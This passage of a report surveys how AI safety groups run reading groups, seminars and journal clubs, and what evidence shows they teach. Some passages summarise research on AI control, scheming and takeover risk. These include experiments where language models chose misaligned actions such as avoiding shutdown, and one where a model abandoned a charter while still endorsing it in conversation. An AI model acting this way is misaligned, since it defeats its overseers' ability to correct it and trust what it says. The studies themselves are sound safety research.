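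CHAI also circulated summaries of new research by email, and these became a public newsletter. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at CHAI and now at Google DeepMind, wrote the emails to summarise the past week's work on alignment. They proved useful enough that he decided to publish them, including the five he had already written, which covered about two months rather than five weeks.

The first issue of the Alignment Newsletter went out on 9 April 2018 to Shah and one test recipient. A year later it had 889 subscribers, more people than Shah thought worked in the field. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah (2019) estimated that each issue took about 15 hours of his time, plus two to five from two other writers. Because he would have done some of the reading anyway, he estimated that the newsletter added eight to ten hours to his week.

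That is a lot of time for one person but little for a field. Shah guessed that between 100 and 200 subscribers were safety researchers. If 150 of them read an issue that took ten extra hours to produce, saving each of them four minutes would make up for those hours.

Shah's first aim was to tell researchers what they should read. He also wrote an opinion on many of the papers, because authors tend to be too positive about their own work and a researcher who wasn't involved can help readers judge its importance. Members of a reading group do this for each other, but newsletter readers can't easily argue back. Shah often talked with one person at CHAI, but otherwise he received a comment on the content only about once every three or four weeks. He couldn't tell whether readers agreed with him, had learned something or had skipped to the links.

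Shah also considered the risk of an information cascade, in which nearly everyone in a field reads the same opinion in the same newsletter, adopts it, and then takes the others' agreement as independent evidence that it's right. He wasn't very worried, because the newsletter covered so many ideas that readers would forget most of them, and because his repeated criticism of one older school of thought hadn't made that school disappear. The same risk exists on a smaller scale in a team that relies on one person to choose and explain its papers.

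Shah's exchange with a reader also provides rare evidence about the companies. The reader suggested that the safety teams at DeepMind or OpenAI might already keep an exhaustive internal database of safety research. Shah was 95 per cent confident that none did, because he knew several people at each and expected they would have asked him first. So in 2019, researchers at the companies probably depended on the same public summaries as everyone else, whatever they discussed in their own meetings.

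By September 2019 the Alignment Newsletter had eight active summarisers, a formal application process and the option of pay, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). It had more than 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to *Alignment Newsletter*, a page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The newest episode of the audio edition listed in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* is number 173, from July 2022. The written newsletter may have continued for longer.

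### Redwood Research

Redwood Research has published much more about what its researchers read than about when they meet. It had about ten people in October 2021, according to the Q&A *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (Shlegeris, 2021), and the 2025 survey gave the same number. A group that small can discuss a lot informally, so Redwood has less need for a formal seminar series than Anthropic does.

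Redwood Research's *Reading List* (2025) has two parts. The first is a quick guide to AI control for readers who want to get up to speed as fast as possible. It has 14 items, including three podcast interviews, and nearly all have a sentence or two on why they are worth the time. The only item marked as external is a long report on whether AI systems might scheme, meaning pretend to share their trainers' aims to gain power later. Redwood suggests that readers might want only the report's first section. The second part of the list covers almost everything Redwood has written about AI risk, for people who want a deep understanding of its worldview.

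A newcomer who follows the reading list will learn to talk to Redwood's researchers but will encounter few people who disagree with them. This is a reasonable way to begin at a group that has invented much of its own vocabulary. In 2022, DeepMind's alignment team took almost the opposite approach with Yudkowsky's arguments.

Julian Stastny, who compiled the list, called reading Redwood's blog posts "formative" in his development (*Linkpost*, Stastny 2025). His experience suggests that a person can learn a good deal of the group's thinking from its writing, without attending any meeting. We can't tell from this whether Redwood expects new staff to read all of it.

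In 2026 Redwood described a reading group from a strategy fellowship it had recently run through a programme called Astra. Redwood's *AI Futurism Reading List* contains the texts that the fellows discussed over four weeks. They covered how soon powerful AI will arrive, how misaligned AI might take over, AI control, and governance. Each week's core reading took less than eight hours, and stars marked where to start for readers with only an hour.

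Redwood recommends key questions and exercises for groups that use the list. In the first week, participants enter their own assumptions into an online model of AI progress and share the resulting forecast. In the second, they estimate the probability of scheming twice, once based on the arguments in a particular report and once based on everything they believe, to separate their opinion of the report from their opinion of the danger.

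The compiler chose ideas that people at Redwood regularly use, and advised readers to consider whether they agree with them and how accurate the predictions have been. This list draws far more on outsiders than Stastny's does, and its optional readings include a rebuttal of a standard argument for expecting scheming. The compiler was much less confident about the governance readings than about the rest. In a comment on the post, one reader offered to go through the list in a Zoom study group or as a havruta, the Jewish practice of studying a text in pairs.

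*The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a four-hour conversation from January 2026 between Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, gives some idea of how two of Redwood's senior people argue. They began with the probability that AI leads to disaster, which Greenblatt said depends on the definition. He put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 35 per cent, and the chance of any catastrophic failure, including seizures of power by humans, at 50 per cent. Shlegeris checked that the 50 per cent included the 35, then asked how good the other half of the possible futures would be.

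Greenblatt thought that even a fairly democratic future under human control might achieve only 10 or 20 per cent of the possible value. Shlegeris found this depressing. Greenblatt told him to look on the bright side, but added that the low figure matters for deciding what to work on. When Greenblatt mentioned going from 10 per cent to 50, Shlegeris interrupted to ask what he meant.

Greenblatt answered with an example. In one world, the chance of an AI takeover is 5 per cent, and humanity otherwise achieves 10 per cent of the possible value. In another, the chance of a takeover is 80 per cent, but humanity otherwise achieves 50 per cent. If a takeover is worth nothing, the first world has an expected value of 9.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.10) and the second 10 per cent (0.20 × 0.50), so the second is slightly better on paper. Greenblatt immediately added that whether anyone should accept such a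 trade was a different question, and that the trade would be an ugly one to make.

In the recording, Shlegeris and his colleague turn vague statements into numbers and immediately ask about them, and neither seems embarrassed to admit confusion. Shlegeris says that Yudkowsky considers one of his philosophical views crazy, and that he doesn't fully understand why. But the two are close colleagues who chose to perform for an audience, and an AI tidied up the transcript. A new employee might find it much harder to interrupt either of them, and the recording doesn't show how often Redwood's staff meet to discuss a paper.

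Apollo Research has also published a reading list, *An Opinionated Evals Reading List*. In it, Hobbhahn acknowledges that researchers can make a lot of progress on evaluations by tinkering, with little attention to the literature, but says that papers by others saved his team "many months of research effort". He and Jérémy Scheurer compiled the list from several they had already written, with suggestions from three colleagues. At least two people at Apollo had therefore been keeping track of the literature for others, though they could have done so by sharing links, without holding meetings.

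### Sharing an audience

A small team that works in a shared office can attend a regular seminar without organising one. FAR.AI hosts talks at FAR.Labs, its office in Berkeley. Its web page *FAR Seminar* describes them as a weekly series and lists 21 talks from February 2024 to October 2025.

An invented example shows why the office matters. A team of five wants a weekly talk for 45 weeks of the year. If the members take turns, each has to speak nine times, and nobody has that many results to present. If they invite outsiders and each talk takes three hours to arrange, the organiser spends 135 hours a year on it. If a third of the team turns up in a typical week, a guest who has crossed the city speaks to only one or two people and probably won't come again.

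If twelve such teams shared a building, a third of their 60 people would make an audience of 20, which is worth travelling for. The organiser's 135 hours a year would come to a little over two hours per person. If all the speakers came from inside the office, each person would need to speak less than once a year. The same calculation applies at Constellation, another shared office in Berkeley, and at the London Initiative for Safe AI.

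The team gives up control over the subject. FAR.AI's speakers have covered category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), attacks on AI systems that play Go, the European Union's code of practice for AI, and a proposed treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. A team that builds monitors for coding agents might want to hear only a quarter of these talks. It would still need its own work-in-progress meeting, because few people want to show a broken experiment to eleven other organisations.

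Speakers can carry ideas between groups that have no joint meetings. For example, anyone who worked in the FAR.Labs building could have questioned Evan Hubinger, Stastny and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, who all gave talks there. Hubinger, whose threat model DeepMind's researchers had reviewed two years earlier, spoke about deceptive alignment in July 2024. Stastny spoke in February 2025 about training language models to fail less severely, and Hobbhahn spoke that October about whether developers can simply train models not to scheme.

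Twenty-one talks in about 89 weeks is roughly one a month, far short of a weekly series. But the list is almost certainly incomplete, because FAR.AI names Anca Dragan and Sam Bowman among its past speakers and neither is on it. The lack of listed talks from 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that the series has stopped.

FHI had a similar arrangement in its last years. In 2021 it moved into Trajan House in Oxford, a former school that it shared with several non-profits. The planners hoped people from different organisations would mix naturally in the lunch room. Sandberg mentions the lunch room approvingly, but people missed the old building's vast whiteboards.

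Other groups have attracted an audience by admitting outsiders. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, has advertised a bi-weekly "Reading and Learning" event on machine-learning papers, its own and other people's. It invited outsiders to attend and present, and told speakers they didn't need to prepare slides, which removes most of the work that discourages people from volunteering.

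Student groups at Harvard and MIT began with about 15 people reading alignment papers together once a week, and within three months had enrolled about 130 in an introductory programme, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. This was too many for a single group, so the organisers divided them into 13 weekly reading groups of about ten, each led by a facilitator with some experience of safety research. About 60 participants were still attending when the organisers wrote their account. Because these were student societies, their figures are a poor guide to attendance in a team whose members are paid.

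The table below lists sessions known to have run in 2026 first, then those that have ended, then uncertain cases. "None identified" again marks a gap in the evidence.

| Group and session | Frequency and dates | Audience and leader | Kind of source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI: annual workshop | Yearly; tenth in 2026 | About 250 invited; leader unknown | CHAI's event page | Ran in 2026 |
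| Redwood Research: reading group for Astra fellows | Four weeks | Fellows; leader unknown | Redwood's blog | Ran in or shortly before 2026; that round has ended |
| FHI and DeepMind: safety seminar | Monthly in 2016 | Researchers from both; speakers from both | FHI's annual review | Ended by April 2024 |
| FHI: AGI study group | Frequency unknown; active during the writing of *Superintelligence* | FHI's researchers; leader unknown | First-hand account | Ended by April 2024 |
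| MIRI and FHI: colloquium series | 22 days in May and June 2016 | About 15 people a day; invited speakers | MIRI's own account | Ended |
| MIRI: research workshops | Two in late summer 2016 | Staff and collaborators at one; audience of the other unknown | MIRI's newsletter | Those two have ended |
| CHAI: weekly seminar or all-hands | Weekly in 2024 and 2025 | Interns and probably staff; an intern spoke in 2025 | Recruiting notice and first-hand account | Unknown |
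| FAR.AI: seminar | "Weekly"; talks listed from February 2024 to October 2025 | People at FAR.Labs; invited speakers | FAR.AI's own page | Unknown |
| Center for AI Safety: Reading and Learning | Bi-weekly; dates unknown | Staff and outsiders; changing speakers | Public invitation | Unknown |
| Redwood Research: staff reading group or seminar | Unknown | Unknown | None identified | Unknown |
| Constellation and London Initiative for Safe AI: talks | Unknown | Unknown | None identified | Unknown |
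| METR, Apollo Research and UK AI Security Institute: any session | Unknown | Unknown | None identified; Apollo has a published reading list | Unknown |

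## How is a session run, and who leads it?

Safety teams have published almost nothing about how they run their sessions. The most useful accounts come from volunteer groups, university laboratories and small companies whose organisers wrote down how they ran sessions and what went wrong. Most of these accounts are advice from experience, so their figures for preparation time and group size are rules of thumb.

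### One person presents

In the most common format, one person summarises a paper for the group. In *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, the host of a long-running online group describes its usual order. Members chat and introduce themselves, the host summarises the text for about half an hour, then everyone discusses it and agrees on next week's reading. The PhD students of the Emory CS Reading Group planned a more strictly timed hour for the summer of 2026, with 20 minutes for the paper, 15 for the presenter's criticisms and open questions, 20 for discussion and 5 for arranging the next session.

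The presenter does nearly all the work. In *How to run a high-energy reading group* (2021), an organiser called Tessa recalls members of a biosecurity group spending between 4 and 20 hours preparing a short talk. The audience can skim the reading, so Tessa would allow up to 15 people.

But often only the presenter reads the paper. Filion (2022), a biologist who saw this format as a PhD student, writes in *Journal clubs, ranked from worst to best* that listeners took in the results superficially and then often attacked the work anyway. A commenter on Tessa's post had noticed the same habit, and said some of the criticisms were wrong because the author wasn't there to answer and the presenter hadn't quite understood the method. The commenter suspected that PhD students who see decent papers attacked every week become afraid to write their own. Filion still thought the format was good for debates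 and new ideas, perhaps because people who hadn't studied the paper felt freer to stray from it.

His favourite is a compressed version in which one coordinator picks four related papers and four people get 15 minutes each. His lab covered more than 100 papers a year this way. He admits that the discussions can be shallow and that the format is very hard on beginners. He thinks beginners should go through their paper with a supervisor at least a day before.

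### Everyone reads beforehand

If everyone has read the paper, the discussion can start almost at once. Yan (2024), who helps run an online club for AI engineers, writes in *How to Run a Weekly Paper Club (and Build a Learning Community)* that preparation takes about an hour per person. He guesses that he loses at least 80 per cent of a session's value when he skips the reading.

Some people come without having done the reading. Tessa describes six people around a table, of whom two have skimmed the text and two haven't opened it, while somebody asks what surprised everyone about the paper. To address this, Filion picked people at random to explain one figure each, which made it embarrassing to arrive unprepared. This worked for the first half of the paper, but many participants had stopped reading there, so the discussion of the later figures often became a monologue. The Jimenez-Gomez lab's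 *Journal Club Rules* also assign each figure to a different person, and they require the organiser to send the paper out on the Thursday before.

A group of two needs no such rules, because they have to cancel if either person hasn't read the paper. Another commenter on Tessa's post advised splitting larger groups into threes and fours for the discussion.

A club can also accept that some people won't have read the paper. *Ten Simple Rules for a Bioinformatics Journal Club* (Lonsdale, Sietsma Penington and colleagues, 2016) describes a fortnightly meeting at 8 a.m. in a Melbourne café, where people who admit they haven't read the paper are only gently teased. The leader gives a short overview, explains why they chose the paper and lets people talk. This suits volunteers who come partly for the company, but a team that needs to decide whether to trust a result would probably want more people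 to read the methods beforehand.

### Everyone reads in the room

The third option is to read together at the start. *Running a Lightweight Research Paper Club* describes how staff at Promptless, a small software company, take printed copies somewhere quiet, read in silence for about 45 minutes and then talk. Princeton students in an alignment group, the *Advanced Reading Group*, also read for about 45 minutes of a 90-minute session.

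A 90-minute session with silent reading takes eight people 12 hours in total. An hour of reading at home followed by an hour's meeting takes 16, if everyone does the reading. A one-hour meeting with a presenter who prepares for 4 to 20 hours takes 12 to 28. Silent reading therefore takes less time than it seems to, and everyone starts the discussion having read something. It works badly for long, dense papers, and fast readers have to wait for slow ones. Tessa suggests reading one section for five or ten minutes and discussing it before moving to the next.

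*Silent Synchronous Reading Sessions*, a 2020 note, describes another version in which people type comments into a shared document as they read, so several conversations can run at once. For example, in a question document from a "paper party" at the AI company Imbue, one person asks how the first step of a training method works. A colleague suggests an equation, the first person doubts it, and the colleague gives up, pointing out that they are both reading the same paper. The first person then apologises in case the question sounded antagonistic, which they probably wouldn't have needed to do face to face.

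Written discussion can also fail completely if people don't set aside time for it. Filion once invited about 300 researchers at his institute to discuss papers in an online forum. The only comment on the first paper was his own, and the group never moved on to a second. He thought the idea might work for a team spread over several sites with a lot of screen time. That description fits Anthropic fairly well, and staff there seem to read and answer each other's Slack notebooks.

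### Everyone has a role

Assigning roles gives each person a reason to read and something to say. In Tessa's version, one person summarises the text in three to five minutes, another brings questions, and others pick out a good passage, look up a confusing term or connect the text to their own life. Tessa wouldn't try this with more than about six people. Ninell, who received funding to run an AI safety reading group in Berkeley in the summer of 2022, used the same roles in groups of four to six. The roles got people to read and talk, but the personal connections were often contrived, and Ninell would have preferred more people bringing questions.

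Alec Jacobson and Colin Raffel developed a more demanding version for their university courses. Their students take turns at seven roles: peer reviewer, archaeologist, academic researcher, industry practitioner, hacker, private investigator and social impact assessor. Other teachers have adapted it. In the University of Washington's *Discussions*, the instructor randomly assigns one student to argue for accepting the paper and another to argue against it. A 2026 course on machine learning in society uses the format because, according to *Role Playing Discussion*, ordinary student presentations engage very few people at a time.

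Time is the main constraint. *Discussion class format*, written by the teacher of another course, gives each presenter about seven minutes plus three for questions. At that rate, seven roles would take 70 minutes. The work is also uneven, since the hacker has to build something while the others mostly read. Some roles lead to stock answers. Jacobson found that students asked about a paper's social impact often described the same apocalypse, whatever the paper was about.

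### A role-playing hour on one paper

Suppose eight members of a safety team meet for an hour to discuss a paper from early 2026. Seven take the roles and the eighth leads the discussion. The lead introduces the paper in 5 minutes and each role gets 5 minutes, including questions, which leaves 17 minutes for open discussion and 3 for deciding what to do next. Everybody has read the paper, and the hacker has spent perhaps half a day on it.

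In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI behaving badly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what the training text contained about AI. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. The rate was only 9 per cent for a model whose training text included about 1 per cent of invented documents in which AI systems behave well.

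The peer reviewer asks whether the second model became better behaved or just learned the test. Tice and colleagues built the invented documents around 2,671 of their own test questions, with an average of 2,815 examples of good behaviour for each. But they held back another 1,503 questions, and on those the rate still fell from 40 per cent to 6. The reviewer accepts that memorising particular scenarios can't fully explain the drop, but points out that every question offers only two options and the team trained each version of the model only once.

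The archaeologist has to find one older text that influenced the paper and one newer text that cites it. The older one is easy to find because Tice and colleagues credit an essay by Alex Turner on "self-fulfilling misalignment". For the newer one, the archaeologist could bring *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which tests whether a model learns compassion better from documents than from questions and answers.

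Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on documents about a fictional charter for allocating cargo runs to ships' crews. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones in which the cheaper crew was chosen against the charter, that figure fell to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter about as often in conversation. So the archaeologist asks whether the improvement that Tice and colleagues found would survive a small amount of later training in the opposite direction.

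The academic researcher proposes a follow-up project and asks whether the improvement would survive reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Tice and colleagues didn't test the kind of reinforcement learning that AI companies now use to train reasoning. Baines and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on a model that answered without reasoning first, and their charter documents made a difference of only 8 per cent, against 34 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning. The project might be affordable, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents in the last 1 per cent of the base model's training.

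The hacker wonders whether the gap would remain if the model had to write its own answer. Training one of these models took about 20,000 hours on a top-end chip, so the hacker can't repeat the experiment, but the models and questions are public. The hacker has put 50 of the held-back questions to both models. That is enough for a first check, because if the true rates are 40 and 6 per cent, the gap is more than four times the standard error. The hacker then removes the two answer options from a few questions and shows the group what the models write.

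The industry practitioner, who has to pitch the method to a company, asks how much it would reduce performance. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47 per cent. A company might worry more about that drop than about the extra training text.

The private investigator looks into the authors and asks what they expected to find. Three of the six work at Geodesic Research, a small group in Cambridge, and the team says that essays by Turner and others heavily influenced the design. The investigator also notices that both papers list a David Africa as an author. If this is the same person, at least one member of the original team was willing to help run a harder test of the idea.

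The social impact assessor asks whether safety researchers should write less about how AI might betray people. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the training text, the model's rate of misaligned choices fell from 45 per cent to 31. Adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better, so perhaps researchers can keep publishing while AI companies add such examples. In their impact statement, Tice and colleagues worry more about people who might use the same method to give a model bad values.

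In the open discussion, the lead asks whether the two papers contradict each other. They may not, because the later training in the first paper mostly concerned other kinds of safety, such as refusing toxic requests, while Baines and colleagues deliberately included examples that conflicted with the charter. The practical question for this team is whether its own fine-tuning data contains even a few such examples, and two people agree to check. A single presenter could have reached the same point only by searching for later papers as well as explaining the first.

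### Unfinished work and outside speakers

Teams have little reason to publish the timetables of their work-in-progress meetings, so there are few public records of them. In a one-hour meeting of five to ten people, a sensible schedule might be 5 minutes for the presenter to explain what they need to decide, 15 to show the data, and 40 for questions. Presenters can easily waste the session by spending half of it on background, as can colleagues who suggest new projects instead of looking for mistakes in this one.

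Baines and colleagues had one result that would have suited such a meeting. Their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, behaved the same however many charter documents they trained it on. If the presenter had shown this result before the team tried a larger model, one colleague might have thought the model was too small, and another might have suspected that the training code never loaded the documents. Asking the model what the charter says would have taken a few minutes and helped to distinguish the two explanations.

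The Emory students hold "vibe coding" sessions where everyone can show rough work. The organisers send out a research problem about two weeks ahead, and each person or pair quickly builds a small solution, with an AI model writing much of the code. They then demonstrate it in three or four minutes. About ten demonstrations fit into the 35 minutes available, so the group doesn't spend the whole session on one person's broken experiment.

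Inviting an outside speaker means less work for the group, and the audience can be any size. The danger is a polished talk followed by polite questions. Reading the speaker's paper first helps, and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) does this regularly. MIT CSAIL's *Reading Group* lists 14 sessions between February and June 2026. Five had a speaker, and every speaker was an author of that session's reading.

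The *Mechanistic Interpretability Reading group*, a weekly online group, held a separate question session with an author. Yan's club also invites authors, one of whom explained why a model called Molmo had such a heavy emphasis on analogue clocks. The club records the walkthrough but not the questions, hoping that people will talk more freely about what they do at work.

### Choosing what to read

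An organiser who chooses every text can build a sequence in which each paper helps with the next, and avoids arguments over what to read. Promptless first let everyone take turns choosing, then gave the job to one person because some members follow research more closely than others. The group then depends on that person's taste. Redwood Research calls the reading list for its fellows "opinionated" and asks readers for suggestions.

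Members may also lose interest without telling anyone. In *Alignment Reading Group Feedback*, the organiser of a group at Oregon State University reported that attendance had dropped and asked whether this was because of the Friday afternoon slot or the heavy focus on interpretability.

Voting shows which papers people want to read. The Emory students nominate papers on Slack and vote with emoji, and student groups in the European research network ELLIS also vote. But voters tend to choose papers they have already heard of, and nobody checks whether the winning papers fit together. When Raffel let a class vote on its readings, some of the papers turned out to be redundant.

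Yan's club lets each week's presenter choose the paper, within the theme of language models. Presenters are therefore enthusiastic, and they bring in papers that no organiser would have found. The Melbourne club covered gene editing, procrastination and how to edit Wikipedia. However, an important paper that nobody volunteers to present never gets discussed.

The MIT laboratory votes on a theme and reads related papers for a few weeks. For a theme on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, the members began with a classic psychology paper on how poorly people explain their own behaviour, then read recent work on whether language models can do better. They would probably never have voted for the psychology paper on its own. A theme can also delay an urgent new paper by a month unless the group interrupts the theme, as the MIT group did in April with a session it labelled "Intermezzo".

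Lonsdale and colleagues add that a very good paper can make a poor session. They advise choosing papers "you respect enough to criticise", keeping dense ones short, and sometimes reading a paper alongside a blog post that harshly criticises it.

### Preparing with language models

Few groups have described how they use language models to prepare. Yan takes a screenshot of an equation he can't follow and asks Claude to explain it. Baines and colleagues used AI to find relevant literature, then read it themselves, but this was for a paper they were writing, not for a meeting.

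*LLM-Paperstorm* (Galke Poech, 2026) describes a teaching activity in which groups of students read a paper with a language model's help, check the model's output against the text, and present both the findings and how well the model did. Galke Poech is also the contact for an AI safety reading group in Denmark, though he doesn't say whether that group uses the activity. *Teaching Critical Appraisal to Residents With an Artificial Intelligence-Integrated No-Prep Journal Club* (Elting, Solano and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a club for junior doctors that uses AI and needs no preparation.

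Checking the output is the important step in Galke Poech's activity. If eight people rely on the same model's summary, one mistake could start an information cascade like the one Shah considered for his newsletter.

### Who leads, and who speaks

A senior researcher who leads the session usually knows which papers matter and can stop a discussion from turning into a pile-on. Filion had seen well-structured sessions under the presenter format, especially where senior scientists insisted on them. But leading sessions takes up the time of some of the team's highest-paid people, and it can make the discussion less honest, because a junior colleague may not want to contradict the person who decides on promotions.

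Ninell and a co-organiser, Karan, tried to reduce deference by encouraging participants not to mention their backgrounds. Their impression was that people questioned each other more and had to justify their claims without referring to where they had worked, though some still showed off their mathematics. The participants were about 20 newcomers, most of whom had little seniority to conceal. A team whose members all know who the manager is can't copy this method, but it can assign roles at random, as the University of Washington course does, which gives a new employee assigned to argue against the paper a good excuse for disagreeing with the boss.

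A senior person can also hold back too much. Raffel tried to keep his seminar egalitarian, and his students told him afterwards that they wished he had given his opinion more often. Having the senior person speak last might be a reasonable compromise.

People also stay quiet for reasons other than rank. In a set of slides, *AI-Enhanced Journal Club*, Ellis (2024) complains that stronger voices dominate large groups while many participants stay silent. Ellis gives no data for this opinion, but most people who have attended a large meeting will recognise the problem.

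A group run by volunteers costs an organisation almost nothing, but it depends on their spare time. The AI company Cohere supports a research community with a reading group on language processing. The reading group met weekly under two leaders, according to an older description, C4AI's *NLP*. Cohere now lists one leader and a session every two weeks, and two of the 2025 recordings are 12 weeks apart. The loss of a leader may explain the slower pace, or interest may have fallen first. A student group at the University of Victoria held at least 42 sessions on AI safety and related subjects from the summer of 2023, according to UVic AI's *AI Ethics Reading Group*. The sessions have since stopped, but the students offer to restart them if enough people ask.

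A rotation shares the work and gives more people practice. The Danish group's schedule, the Inversion Lab for AI Safety's *AI Safety Readings*, lists four different presenters for its first four papers of 2026. The Emory students also rotate the note-taker, who posts three to five points within a day. But someone still has to remind the next presenter, book the room and find a replacement when a presenter falls ill. Yan advises asking for next week's volunteer at the start of each session. Lonsdale and colleagues recommend a short guide for first-time leaders and a record of who led, how many came and what they read. Both would help a new organiser take over.

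Paid staff can do the chores that volunteers neglect. With funding, Ninell prepared note templates, set up shared folders and bought snacks. Ninell came to believe that there "can't be enough micromanagement". But the participants were mostly students in Berkeley for the summer, and the group mostly died out after a final retreat. Programme staff can avoid this disappointment by setting an end date in advance, as Redwood did with its four-week group for fellows.

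The best-documented change of leaders is in the AI Safety Evals Reading Group, a volunteer group that studies how to test AI systems. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, sponsors the group but doesn't manage it. Matt Broerman presented the first two papers in the group's log, in April 2025, and last appears in it in March 2026. Andreas Turanski, the current host, first appears in April 2026. The group met every week from 13 January to 4 August 2026. Turanski and the co-host at the time, Mark Keavney, led 10 of those 30 sessions, and authors presenting their own papers led another 9.

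By autumn, the BlueDot Evals Reading Group, as it was then called, had a new co-host, Nange Sam, who had presented a paper in July. The group had also booked Jonathan Bostock for 27 October to discuss the stress tests he and Baines had run on alignment midtraining.

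## Do these sessions teach people anything or improve a team's decisions?

Nobody appears to have published a study of how internal reading groups affect AI safety teams. The closest evidence on learning comes from hospitals and a training programme for new safety researchers, while the closest on decisions comes from psychology experiments in which small groups choose between options.

### What doctors learn from journal clubs

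*Impact of a medical journal club on house-staff reading habits* (Linzer et al., 1988) reports a trial that randomly assigned 44 medical interns to a journal club or a control series of seminars. The interns took a test before and after, with an average of five journal club sessions in between.

The largest difference was in reading habits, which 86 per cent of interns in the journal club group said had improved, compared with none in the control group. Knowledge of epidemiology and biostatistics also rose more in the journal club group. But both groups improved only slightly at critically appraising an article, with no significant difference between them.

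Critical appraisal is the skill a safety team would care about most, so this result is disappointing, but it is also weak evidence. If the groups were equal, each had 22 interns, and a trial of that size can reliably detect only a large difference of about 0.85 standard deviations. Five sessions may also be too few. Interns who attended more sessions tended to gain more knowledge, but they may have been keener to begin with.

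The result on reading, by contrast, is very large, but the interns were reporting on themselves and could probably guess what the organisers hoped to hear. Even so, politeness alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 86 per cent and zero.

Later trials have not made the case for journal clubs much stronger. In *The use of journal clubs to teach evidence-based medicine to health professionals*, Ilic, de Voogt and Oldroyd (2020) found only five randomised trials, with 378 participants in total. Members of journal clubs scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on knowledge than people who received other kinds of professional education, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.39, so the true effect could be slightly negative or moderately useful. The groups did not differ significantly in attitudes or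 in the use of evidence-based practices.

These trials compared journal clubs with other teaching. They suggest that people learn about as much from a journal club as from a decent alternative, not that they learn nothing. For a safety team, the alternative might be a course, a newsletter or an hour reading the paper alone.

Earlier systematic reviews were more encouraging, largely because they also accepted weaker studies. A 2008 review covered 21 papers, of which more than 80 per cent reported better knowledge and critical appraisal. None reported whether the doctors had applied what they discussed to their clinical work. A 2011 review covered 18 studies, of which 16 used self-reported measures and only four used validated tests. All seven studies that measured confidence in critical appraisal reported an improvement, as did five of the seven that tested the skill.

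Doctors' confidence may therefore grow faster than their ability. *Planning and executing orthopedic journal clubs*, a guide for surgeons, similarly reports that self-assessments in the literature show more improvement than objective measurements. After a year of critiquing papers every week, members of a safety team could easily feel much more rigorous and still miss the same flaws in their own experiments.

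More recent studies have mostly collected participants' opinions. Belote, MacKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Journal Club Revitalization Initiative at an Academic Infectious Disease Fellowship Program*, surveyed satisfaction before and after a hospital introduced debates and sessions on landmark papers. Wenke, Wiseman and colleagues (2025), in *What do clinicians perceive as the effective implementation strategies*, asked clinicians what keeps a journal club going. Nurses interviewed for *Professional experiences with journal club implementation in postgraduate nursing* linked passive lectures to disengagement. These answers can help organisers improve attendance, but they don't measure whether anyone has become a better judge of evidence.

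The finding about reading habits probably applies best to AI safety, because people in most jobs read more when colleagues expect them to have read something by a set date. The findings about knowledge apply less well, because the interns were learning standard statistics, which a test can cover. Safety teams often read papers on which experts disagree, and their experienced members already know the basic methods.

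### What participants thought of the sessions at MATS

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for about two months of research. Its staff ask the participants, called scholars, to rate nearly every part of the programme.

In June 2023, 69 scholars in MATS's summer programme were due to complete the Alignment 201 course in four remote discussion sessions before starting their research. They rated the course 6.8 out of 10 on average, according to MATS's review of the programme. The course's net promoter score was −18, meaning that the share of people who gave it 6 or less was 18 percentage points higher than the share who gave it 9 or 10. About a quarter of the scholars attended no sessions, and about 15 per cent attended all four.

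The attendance figures reflect the mentors' choices as much as the sessions themselves. Many mentors had set their own reading lists, and some told their scholars to treat the course as a low priority. Several scholars attributed much of the course's value to their facilitator's experience and insight.

The following winter MATS replaced the course with seven weekly discussions of questions such as how hard alignment is and what AI companies are doing. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Kidd and Vaughan, 2024) reports that the median scholar attended four of the seven. Just over half wanted fewer discussions, and another 6 per cent wanted many fewer. One scholar complained that each session and its reading took about half a day, which became harder to spare as deadlines approached. Another found the conversation a bit basic for people who already followed the online debates.

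Scholars also mentioned benefits that may not show up in a rating. One said the random groups introduced them to colleagues they would not otherwise have met. Another thought the sessions would have been more useful with harder technical texts, which people might not make the effort to understand without extra motivation. This fits the experience of the interns, since the journal club mainly gave them a reason to read.

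MATS then made the discussions voluntary and ran them over fewer weeks. It also marked a few core readings in the next version of its curriculum, because many scholars couldn't find time for the full list.

Seminars did somewhat better. MATS held 12 with guest speakers that winter, and scholars rated them 6.8 on average, on a scale from 1 ("not worth attending") to 10 (a significant change in the listener's research interests or priorities). A third of the ratings were for talks that had exceeded expectations, and 23 per cent were for talks that had fallen short. Although 6.8 is a good score on that scale, the median scholar considered seminars only a small portion of the programme's value and the ten weeks of mentorship a significant portion.

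The summer scholars rated in-person seminars 0.9 points higher than remote ones. MATS would choose the in-person format if all else were equal, but it warned that the comparison also depends on which researchers live near San Francisco and which scholars attend. A couple of scholars gave seminars that their peers rated well, even compared with talks by experienced researchers. This is encouraging for small teams that can't attract famous speakers.

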